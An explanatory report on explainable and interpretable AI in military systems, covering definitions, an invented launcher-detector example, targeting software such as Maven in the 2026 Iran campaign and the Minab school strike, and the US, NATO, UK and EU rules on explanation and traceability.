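# Explainable and interpretable AI for military use: requirements, research gaps and the path from laboratory to field

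## What do "explainable" and "interpretable" mean for a military system?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are accountable for them. It matters to armed forces because much of their newer software relies on machine learning, which means it learns tasks from examples instead of following steps that an engineer wrote. Such software sorts drone images, ranks targets, flies aircraft and drafts intelligence reports. Often even the engineers who made it cannot tell why it produced a particular result.

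Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a system's outputs in terms that a particular person can use. A system may therefore be explainable to its developer but not to a pilot. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model (the trained program at the system's core) works, by reading it directly or by studying its internals.

Not everyone uses the words this way. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects differing definitions of explainable AI. Some require an explanation to show the system's inner workings, some require non-technical language, and others require help in deciding how far to trust a recommendation. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) tries to merge the competing definitions into one set. In *XAI* (2019), Gunning, Stefik and colleagues doubt that a single set can exist, because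 what counts as an explanation depends on the task and on what the user already knows.

### Written rules and learned weights

On 22 March 2003 a US Army Patriot missile shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The written criteria for this classification covered the track's flight profile and the lack of a reply to the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the breadth of these criteria to the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It counted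 them among eight contributory factors, along with crew training and a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment.

This is about as good as an explanation of what the computer did can be. Investigators could identify what was wrong with the computer's rule and recommend a better one.

A learned model offers no such rule to read. Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, whose basic unit does a small piece of arithmetic:

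output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

For an image, the x's are the brightness values of the pixels. The w's are the weights, which set how much each input counts; b is a fixed offset, and f is a simple function that bends or cuts off the sum. A network stacks layers of these units, each feeding the next, and may hold many millions of weights. Engineers choose the layout and the training examples, and training sets the weights. It starts with more or less random values, compares the network's output with the right answer for each example, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network may work very well, but usually no single weight stands for "wheel" or "launch tube". Whatever the network has learned about such things is spread across a great many weights.

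A model can be hard to understand even when none of it is secret. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that anyone with access can print every weight and intermediate value, but nobody could understand or use the printout except for trivial problems.

Armed forces and their suppliers first tried AI based on written rules. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha recall that these early systems could supply a trace of their inference steps. But the systems proved too brittle for the real world, and the traces did not satisfy users because a summary of inner workings is not in itself an explanation. David Gunning, who worked at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that people "could never quite specify knowledge in the right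 way". He and Aha also write that the most accurate learning methods often appear to be the hardest to explain, though their graph of this trade-off is notional and not based on measurements.

### An invented launcher detector

An invented system, the launcher detector, will help explain the remaining terms. It is a neural network that receives still images from a surveillance drone, draws a box around anything that resembles a mobile missile launcher, and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. Boxes that score above 0.8 go to an intelligence analyst, who decides whether to report a launcher to the commander. Most of the training images show open country in summer, from a slanting angle. One morning the detector draws a box around a vehicle at the edge of a wood and scores it 0.93.

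The analyst wants to know why the detector drew a box around this vehicle, which calls for an explanation of one output. Whoever tested the detector wanted to know what it generally treats as a launcher and where it goes wrong, which calls for an explanation of the whole model. Gunning and Aha's list of questions that users ask a system includes both "Why did you do that?", which is about one output, and "When do you fail?", which is about the model. Sheh and Monteath find that researchers have largely neglected explanations of the whole model, although these are relevant to whether a system will cope with new cases.

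Explanations also differ in where they come from. If the detector were a short decision tree (is the vehicle longer than ten metres, does it carry a cylinder, and so on), the analyst could follow the branches and read off the reason. With a neural network, the analyst usually has to rely on a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. One common form is a heat map that colours the pixels with the most influence on the score. Some methods fall in between and use the network's internal values, but Sheh and Monteath caution that even these are not guaranteed to describe the operation that produced the decision.

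Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the output, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. Suppose the heat map highlights a cylinder on the back of the vehicle. The analyst finds this convincing, but the detector's score may have depended mostly on the churned earth around the wheels. Sheh and Monteath compare this problem to curve-fitting. Infinitely many functions pass through a single data point, and infinitely many explanations fit a single decision, though only one matches the actual process. The person reading an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is the correct one.

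Whether a reconstructed explanation is acceptable depends on its purpose. Sheh and Monteath concede that people's accounts of their own decisions are often reconstructions too, and they would accept a plausible story for a service robot that has puzzled its owner. They would not accept one for correcting faults, predicting behaviour in a critical system or holding someone accountable, and explanations of the launcher detector would have to serve all three purposes.

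Even a faithful heat map would not show how the detector came to weigh those pixels as it does. Sheh and Monteath describe a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which features led to the error and what in the training caused it, because the cause may indicate where else the error will recur. Finding that cause requires traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records the data, design choices and events behind an output. A system can be traceable without being explainable. The owners of the launcher detector might have logged every training image, software version and score and still not know why the vehicle by the wood scored 0.93.

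The wood is itself a reason for caution, because so much of the training imagery showed open country. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an example from a US Air Force test of an experimental target recogniser. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, was more worried that the program's confidence in these results stayed at around 90 per cent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Whatever the cause, an analyst cannot treat a high confidence score as evidence that the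 model is working with data similar to its training data.

### Four kinds of system

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) criticize debates about "military AI" for lumping together systems with quite different problems. Their criticism also applies to explanation, since what people need explained depends on what the software does.

The launcher detector is a classifier, which assigns labels to sensor data. People need to know which cue in the data led to the label and whether that cue will be reliable elsewhere. The likely weaknesses depend on the type of data. Wood and colleagues note that face recognition raises worries about bias and false matches, whereas software that summarises intercepted speech may misinterpret a harmless local expression. Accuracy also depends on conditions. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites,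 Maven, a US military targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. These figures are at least two years old and may not describe the current software.

A decision support system analyses information and recommends options to a person who decides. Militaries have had these systems since the 1970s, at first as elaborate decision trees, and machine learning has widened what they do. Lavender, an Israeli system that Wood and colleagues describe from press interviews with intelligence analysts, scores people on data such as phone metadata, social media connections and changes of address, then ranks them by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* reports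 that the Maven Smart System helped to generate and prioritise targets in this year's war between the United States and Iran. A person given a ranking will naturally ask why one option is above another and what the system left out. The second question is harder to answer. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on AI-written courses of action whose errors were subtle, along the lines of failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. A list of reasons in favour of a plan would not reveal such an error.

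Vehicles and weapons raise a different problem because their software takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Engineers often train this software, called a control policy, by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts its weights to increase that reward. Fortune (2024) reports that software on the US Air Force's Vista jet learns in a simulator and then flies, and the flight data go back into the simulator. The German firm Helsing's Centaur software has flown a Gripen fighter in mock combat against a human pilot, with a safety pilot on board. Some learned policies may end up in autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Simpler autonomous weapons that do not rely on learning have existed for decades. Gunning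 expected that an operator whose unmanned vehicle had turned around halfway through a mission would want a debrief explaining why. The operator also needs some idea of what the vehicle will do next time, which a replay of the last mission cannot provide.

Language models, which generate text, are the newest type of AI in military use and already the most widespread. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for them, had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The trouble with them is that the source of a given statement can be hard to trace. In September CNN reported, from anonymous sources, that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because intelligence indicated that it carried components for nuclear weapons. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*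 says that an analyst had asked a chatbot about reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air. If the account is right (the Pentagon had issued no statement on it), the standard format would have made the claim harder to trace to a chatbot. A language model will also give reasons for its output on request, but those reasons are generated text too and may not reflect how it produced the output.

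An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools and memory, so explaining its output also requires reconstructing its chain of actions. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes agents in defensive and offensive cyber work whose output humans still check. The checker needs to find the step that went wrong, which may be well before the visible error.

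### Who asks, and when

DARPA ran a research programme on explainable AI from 2017. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek, charts the people who might want an explanation: AI experts who design and debug the system, subject experts who test it, service members who use it, commanders, and policymakers or regulators. Developers want fine detail they can use to change the system. Service members and commanders want help with decisions and a justification for what they did. Regulators want to see that the pattern of decisions is defensible and follows the rules. A timeline beneath the chart runs from first concept, through testing and acceptance, to operational use and after-action reviews.

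The chart has no separate place for the military lawyer who advises on a strike or the investigator who arrives after an accident. Both need one, since neither built the system or used it and each must reach a judgement that others will contest. For the invented launcher detector, the requests might look like this:

| Who | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before fielding | Which features of the training images drive the score, and what images are missing? |
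| Tester | Before fielding | In what terrain, weather and camera angles does it miss launchers or flag lorries? |
| Operator (the analyst) | In use | Why did this vehicle get a box, and is there reason to doubt it? |
| Commander | Before and during an operation | How far can the unit rely on it here, this week? |
| Lawyer | Before fielding and before a strike | Can it tell launchers from civilian vehicles well enough, and what else supports this target? |
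| Investigator | After an event | Which image, software version and threshold led to the report, and could it happen again? |

These people differ in how much time they have as much as in their expertise. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, while the Ministry of Defence published its summary of the inquiry about fourteen months after the shooting. Sheh and Monteath observe that forensic users demand the most about where an explanation comes from but may demand the least about how it is presented, because they are willing to work at understanding it. An operator with one minute to decide can use only an explanation that is clear at a glance, and has no time to check whether it is faithful.

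## Why do defence planners want AI they can explain?

When DARPA began its programme on explainable AI, it based the case on the questions users would ask. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists six: why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when users can trust it, and how they can correct its errors. Gunning had two users in mind. An analyst searching masses of images and video would have to decide which of the software's finds to report, and an operator of autonomous vehicles would use the debrief to decide which tasks to delegate next time. Gunning wanted users to have "appropriate" trust rather than simply more trust, so an explanation that led the operator to stop using a bad system would have counted as a success.

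The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* argues that a system can be hard to predict when engineers cannot explain its outputs, which can make advanced AI hard to use in defence and other fields "where lives are at stake". The plan therefore recommends a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, the control of AI systems and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a system). It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security weaknesses, among other things.

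The government wants interpretability so that the armed forces can use more AI, not to restrain its use. This is consistent with the rest of the plan, much of which is about removing regulation. The argument is weakest where it moves from explaining a system to predicting its behaviour, since engineers can sometimes predict a system they cannot explain if they have tested it enough.

Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports on a panel about drone defence at the Air and Space Cyber Conference in September 2026. Michael Hiatt told the panel that an airman's trust in the system is crucial when a threat leaves only seconds to react. Hiatt is chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, so this was a supplier's view and not an Air Force position. He described an airman who pushes the button because they know the weapon will bring the drone down cheaply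 and with little collateral damage. Good test results could give the airman that confidence without any explanation. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions, none of which is an explanation.

### Six reasons for wanting an explanation

Operators and analysts need to know when to rely on an output. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations. The analyst with the invented launcher detector needs a short explanation of one output that can expose an error as well as confirm a success. A heat map centred on the churned earth would do this, as would a note that the drone took the image from an angle rare in the training data. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means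 accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, and an explanation that always sounds convincing makes this harder.

Testers want to find faults before fielding, so they need an explanation of the whole model. Suppose tests show that the detector misses launchers under trees. An explanation might reveal that it relies on open ground around a vehicle, and the testers would then know to try car parks and quarries too. One of DARPA's teams, at Oregon State University, set out to build an interface that would let test pilots examine learned software in this way before accepting it. The team planned to work with strategy games rather than real aircraft.

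Enemies may also feed the software false data. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* predicts that adversaries will attack the data that decision support systems learn from and analyse. These systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have an incentive to mix secret intelligence with commercial and open sources. AI also makes it easy to produce synthetic images and forged documents in quantity. Testers can find out which cues a model depends on. If the launcher detector depends on churned earth, an enemy could fool it by churning the earth around a dummy. Intelligence staff need to see which sources an assessment rests on, so that they notice when it depends entirely on one document. There is no report that anyone planted false data in the case of the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded. But if someone had forged the manifest, the chatbot's mixture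 of open and secret sources could have hidden the forgery.

Commanders and their lawyers have a legal duty to check a target before they attack it. They need to know what evidence identifies the target as military, how old that evidence is, and who has confirmed it. How the AI model works matters less to them, unless its output is their only evidence.

If an attack goes wrong, an investigator has to establish why. That requires traceability above all, and the records must cover both the software's output and what people did with it. If an explanation is plausible but misrepresents how the software reached its output, investigators could blame or repair the wrong thing.

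Finally, planners want AI they can explain so that people will accept it. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) reports that US service leaders want to move faster with AI but acknowledge concerns about trusting it fully. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that operators bypass systems they distrust, and that commanders will field only systems that have passed tests they trust. Opacity may not be the main obstacle for ordinary users. In a survey at Luke Air Force Base that drew more than 170 responses, many airmen were unsure how to use AI effectively and within approved guidelines, according to EIN Presswire's *Luke Air Force Base shaping how the Air Force integrates artificial intelligence*. The survey team warned that airmen might avoid AI or turn to unapproved tools. Clear rules and training would help them more than explanatory heat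 maps would. Allies are in a harder position, because a government that joins a strike on a target ranked by American software would have to justify the attack at home, probably without access to the software or all of the intelligence behind it.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

All six reasons are relevant to the air campaign that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. War on the Rocks, citing Pentagon data, reports 13,000 strikes over 38 days, roughly 340 a day. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the same figure for the first month, but for targets rather than strikes.

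Palantir's Maven Smart System was central to this work. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes software that combines more than 150 data inputs and sits between the first intelligence reports and the later stages of review. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

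Two senior officials have confirmed that US forces used AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that his forces were using advanced AI tools to sift data and decide faster. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave more detail in a sworn court declaration on 15 June. According to Ekonomist's Turkish report *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı*, he stated that Maven, with the language model Grok inside it, had enabled US forces to direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours.

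Accounts conflict on what the language models did. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Stanley's declaration concerned Grok, a model from another company, xAI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who credited Maven as a whole with identifying the top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons. Different models may have done different jobs. Much less needs explaining when a model points out a building for an analyst to examine than when it puts the building on a strike list.

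Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to produce as many potential high-value targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more and faster strikes will win the war, and even a good explanation of each target would have left that question open.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times, the wall between the school and the base was built between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch, and by the time of the war the school had its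 own website.

US intelligence still classified the site as a Guard facility. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg there had been clear evidence of the change. One analyst noticed it as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* also reports a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the staff's images were somewhat older or did not show the same detail.

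Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The officials said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for this work, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

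The Pentagon's findings remain secret. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, although officials described it as nearly complete. In late November, Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, still described the results as unpublished. Both the House committee's defence bill and the Senate's draft would require the Pentagon to release the report.

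In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the Minab school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made a similar argument about outdated intelligence in March. The White House rejected the UN finding. Its spokeswoman said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports.

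The evidence that a US missile hit the school is strong. Weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, and officials have told several news organisations that the US military was responsible. The same organisations agree that old intelligence was a cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The claim that staff relied too heavily on AI has weaker support. It comes from unnamed officials who have seen the investigation, and Palantir disputes that its software was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people. Investigators did examine whether an AI model caused the error, but none of these accounts describes a model misidentifying the school as a military building. People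 had classified the site years earlier, and the software appears to have reproduced their mistake.

### Could an explanation have saved the school?

If an officer had asked Maven why the Minab site was on the list, a faithful answer might have been that the database classified it as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, and that the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. That answer would have sounded convincing and might have reassured the officer, even though the building was a school. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared current satellite photographs with older ones.

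Showing the dates of the last check and the newest image would have been more useful, and would have required only good records, not insight into a neural network. But such warnings may already have existed. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the target-development platform contained alerts. This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's account of staff who expected Maven to warn them, though the two reports may concern different software or different people. If CNN's sources are right, a better explanation would not have given officials the time or willingness they lacked to act on a warning.

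If Maven had no access to the analyst's note from 2019, no explanation of its output could have drawn on that note. An explanation of the system's limits would have been the most likely to help. Staff who knew that Maven did not check for stale intelligence would have had a reason to check for themselves. A page in a manual could have described this limit, which would have answered Gunning's question about when a system fails. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some anomalies. This extra check on the data may do more to protect another school than an explanation of how Maven ranks targets.

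### Seconds for the operator, months for the investigator

The reasons for wanting explanations conflict most over the time available for decisions. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. AI's growing role in identifying and recommending targets leaves people less time to intervene. According to War on the Rocks, intelligence officials have publicly committed to a goal of using Maven to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If a hundred people shared the work equally and took no breaks, each would have six minutes per decision.

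Planning tools create a similar problem. In US Air Force experiments in 2025, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battle problems within an hour, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*. A commander could not read a paragraph of reasons for each of the roughly 300 solutions per problem. Joseph Chapa, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston's centre for applied ethics, says armed forces adopt these systems to speed up decisions but must slow down to verify the results, Wattan News Agency reports.

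Someone investigating Minab would want the full history of the database entry, the date of every image, the version of each model that handled the site, and a record of every alert and who dismissed it. An operator with seconds to act might be able to use only one line of this, such as a warning that nobody has checked the site for seven years. A designer has to choose that line in advance by guessing which fault is most likely, so the operator will get no warning of a fault the designer did not foresee.

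Planners' aims can also conflict for reasons other than speed. A simple, confident explanation may win over reluctant troops but also lead them to accept outputs they should question. A detailed account of which cues a detector depends on would help its testers, but if it leaked, it would help an enemy just as much.

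## What do military rules and policies require?

Both law and policy affect whether a military AI system must be explainable. The law of war binds states, but its main treaties predate modern machine learning and contain no duty to explain software. Most of the texts that do mention explanation are policies, which a government writes for its own officials and can change. The requirements therefore depend largely on the exact wording of these policies, especially on who must understand a system and how well.

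### The Pentagon's ethical principles

In February 2020 the US defence secretary adopted five ethical principles requiring the Pentagon's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reprints them in full. Traceability requires transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. It also requires "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it is developed and operated.

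The word "explainable" does not appear in the principles. Since a system can be traceable without being explainable, the owners of the launcher detector could claim to comply because they have complete records and well-trained analysts. A critic could reply that anyone who does not know the reason for a score lacks an appropriate understanding of the technology. The principles do not define "appropriate" or identify the relevant personnel, so this argument cannot be settled from the text.

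In 2021 the Pentagon followed the principles with a memo of six tenets on responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review in October 2026 of how far projects follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed their weak legal status, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said, and not a department instruction.

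GAO surveyed ten officials about ten projects, out of more than 300 that the Pentagon is building. Four officials said the requirements for their projects did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps, and some projects were at an early stage, so the answers may make compliance look worse than it will be. Ten projects are also too few for a reliable rate. The office that helps teach the guidelines has been allowed to employ ten people since 2023, but had filled only three posts by February and is unlikely to fill the rest.

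### Directive 3000.09

The weapons directive, 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and binds every part of the Pentagon. It covers autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It comes closest of the American texts to requiring explanation. Designers must use appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

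Under the clause's wording, relevant personnel must be able to give an explanation, but the operator is not entitled to receive one. A test officer who can explain the design might satisfy the clause even if the soldier at the controls cannot. The explanation must cover the technology and its data, which need not mean every output. A team could describe how the network learns and what images it learned from, yet be unable to explain any individual shot. On a stricter reading, the trained model is itself part of the technology, so the team must be able to explain why it behaves as it does. The directive's glossary does not define "explainable".

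The directive sets a separate rule for operators' controls and displays. These must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive's example is a display that makes clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. A screen that showed whether the weapon was searching, tracking or engaging would meet much of this rule, even if it gave no reason for the choice of target.

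What the clause on explanation requires also depends on the stakes, because designers must match their measures to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by outsiders. This is sensible, since a weapon that intercepts missiles over open sea needs less scrutiny than one that targets vehicles near a town. But it leaves the project team to judge how much explanation is enough.

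The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover the launcher detector on its unarmed surveillance drone, but it would apply if engineers put the same network into a munition that chose its own targets. The directive probably does not cover Maven either, because Maven is a decision support system and not part of any one weapon. The boundary is blurred, however, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose software identifies or prioritises targets for an operator. If Maven is excluded, the Pentagon's clearest requirement for explanation did not apply when Maven helped to draw up the target lists for Iran.

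Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and that AI-enhanced decisions need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

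Under the directive, three top officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The directive lists seven points for them to verify at each stage, and neither list names explainability. The officials could complete the pre-fielding list without asking whether anyone can explain the model. They do have to check that operators can understand the interface, that training covers the system's capabilities and limitations, and that its use will be consistent with the ethical principles.

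Weapons exempt from this review include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack and select only equipment as targets. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The duty to build in explainable technology still applies in these cases, but senior officials have one less opportunity to enforce it.

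### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It covers all the AI that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies adopt, including chatbots and Maven as well as weapons. Under the heading of assurance, these bodies must ensure that AI is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum contains no form of the words "explain", "interpret", "transparent" or "trace".

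Under its definitions, an agency could comply without explaining anything. Reliability is the ability to perform as required under given conditions, and robustness is the ability to keep performing under varied ones, including conditions outside those intended. Testers can measure both without examining a system's internal workings. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct them. Steerability, the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards a set of objectives, comes closest to addressing those internal workings. But engineers shape a network's internal behaviour whenever they train it, usually without being able to interpret the result.

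The same administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 recommended research on interpretability. The two documents are compatible if the White House regards explanation as something to study for now but not yet to demand. The memorandum contains a partial substitute for traceability. It requires that no company be able to "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so officials should at least know when a model has changed. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, which they will publish only "where appropriate".

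The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for tighter definitions of autonomous weapons. Definitions also matter to explanation because they determine which systems the clause covers. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by the Russian-language outlet RTVI. No publication has been reported since, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

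It is therefore unknown whether the clause on explanation will survive. The drafters must make the new directive consistent with the memorandum, which neither requires explanation nor rules it out. Congress could also intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on the subject, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

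The Pentagon has become more specific about record-keeping. An instruction from its chief information officer took effect on 8 September and applies to teams that use AI to develop software. They must record the "models, versions, and significant datasets" used to generate or test the software, to allow "traceability of AI-driven components", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An auditor can easily check whether this record exists. But the instruction concerns AI as a programmer's tool, so the record could help identify which model wrote a weapon's code but would do little to explain why the weapon's own model chose a target.

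### NATO, Britain and the European Union

NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles of responsible use, including "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review methods and verification by NATO or member states. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept the six principles. They are a political commitment, and NATO cannot penalise an ally that fields a system nobody can explain. The wording also allows an ally that cannot explain a model to rely on review and testing instead.

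The British Ministry of Defence's policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) includes a principle called "understanding", which requires "relevant individuals" to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. Designers must build the means to do so into the systems. The statement acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are black boxes and hard to explain fully. In those cases, the ministry must be able to audit either the system or its outputs to a level that satisfies the people formally responsible for the system.

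Auditing a system's outputs is an alternative to explaining how it works. If auditors compared the launcher detector's boxes with what ground patrols later found, the officer responsible could accept the result without any insight into the network. The British principle covers outputs as well as technology, so in that respect it goes further than the American directive. JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication of November 2024, turns the British principles into direction for defence projects. It requires teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and gives senior officers responsibility for AI in the main parts of the ministry. It binds the ministry's staff but is not a statute.

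The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the strictest general law on AI, does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble gives two reasons: national security is the responsibility of the member states, and international law is a better framework for military AI. If a supplier also sold the launcher detector to a civilian border agency, the Act would cover that use.

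Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, a person whom an authority refuses a welfare benefit on the basis of such a system can demand a meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision. Because of the exemption, someone whom a purely military system ranks as a threat has no such right under the Act. An army obviously cannot explain its targeting to the people it is targeting. But the exemption also removes the duty to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its own users to interpret the output, and secrecy does not justify this in the same way.

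### Explanation or foreseeable effects?

The duties most relevant to military AI come from the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 covers any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Before using it, the state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol does not prescribe a method for this review, and states need not publish the results. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the Pentagon intends to acquire or modify.

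A reviewer needs to know whether the weapon's users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For an artillery shell, she can learn this from ballistics and test firings. For an armed version of the launcher detector, she might have good test results from open country in summer. She could approve the weapon for those conditions and forbid its use near woodland without knowing how the network works. If the army later wanted to use it near woodland, she would need either more tests or evidence that the network relies on cues that still work among trees. An explanation of the whole model could provide that evidence.

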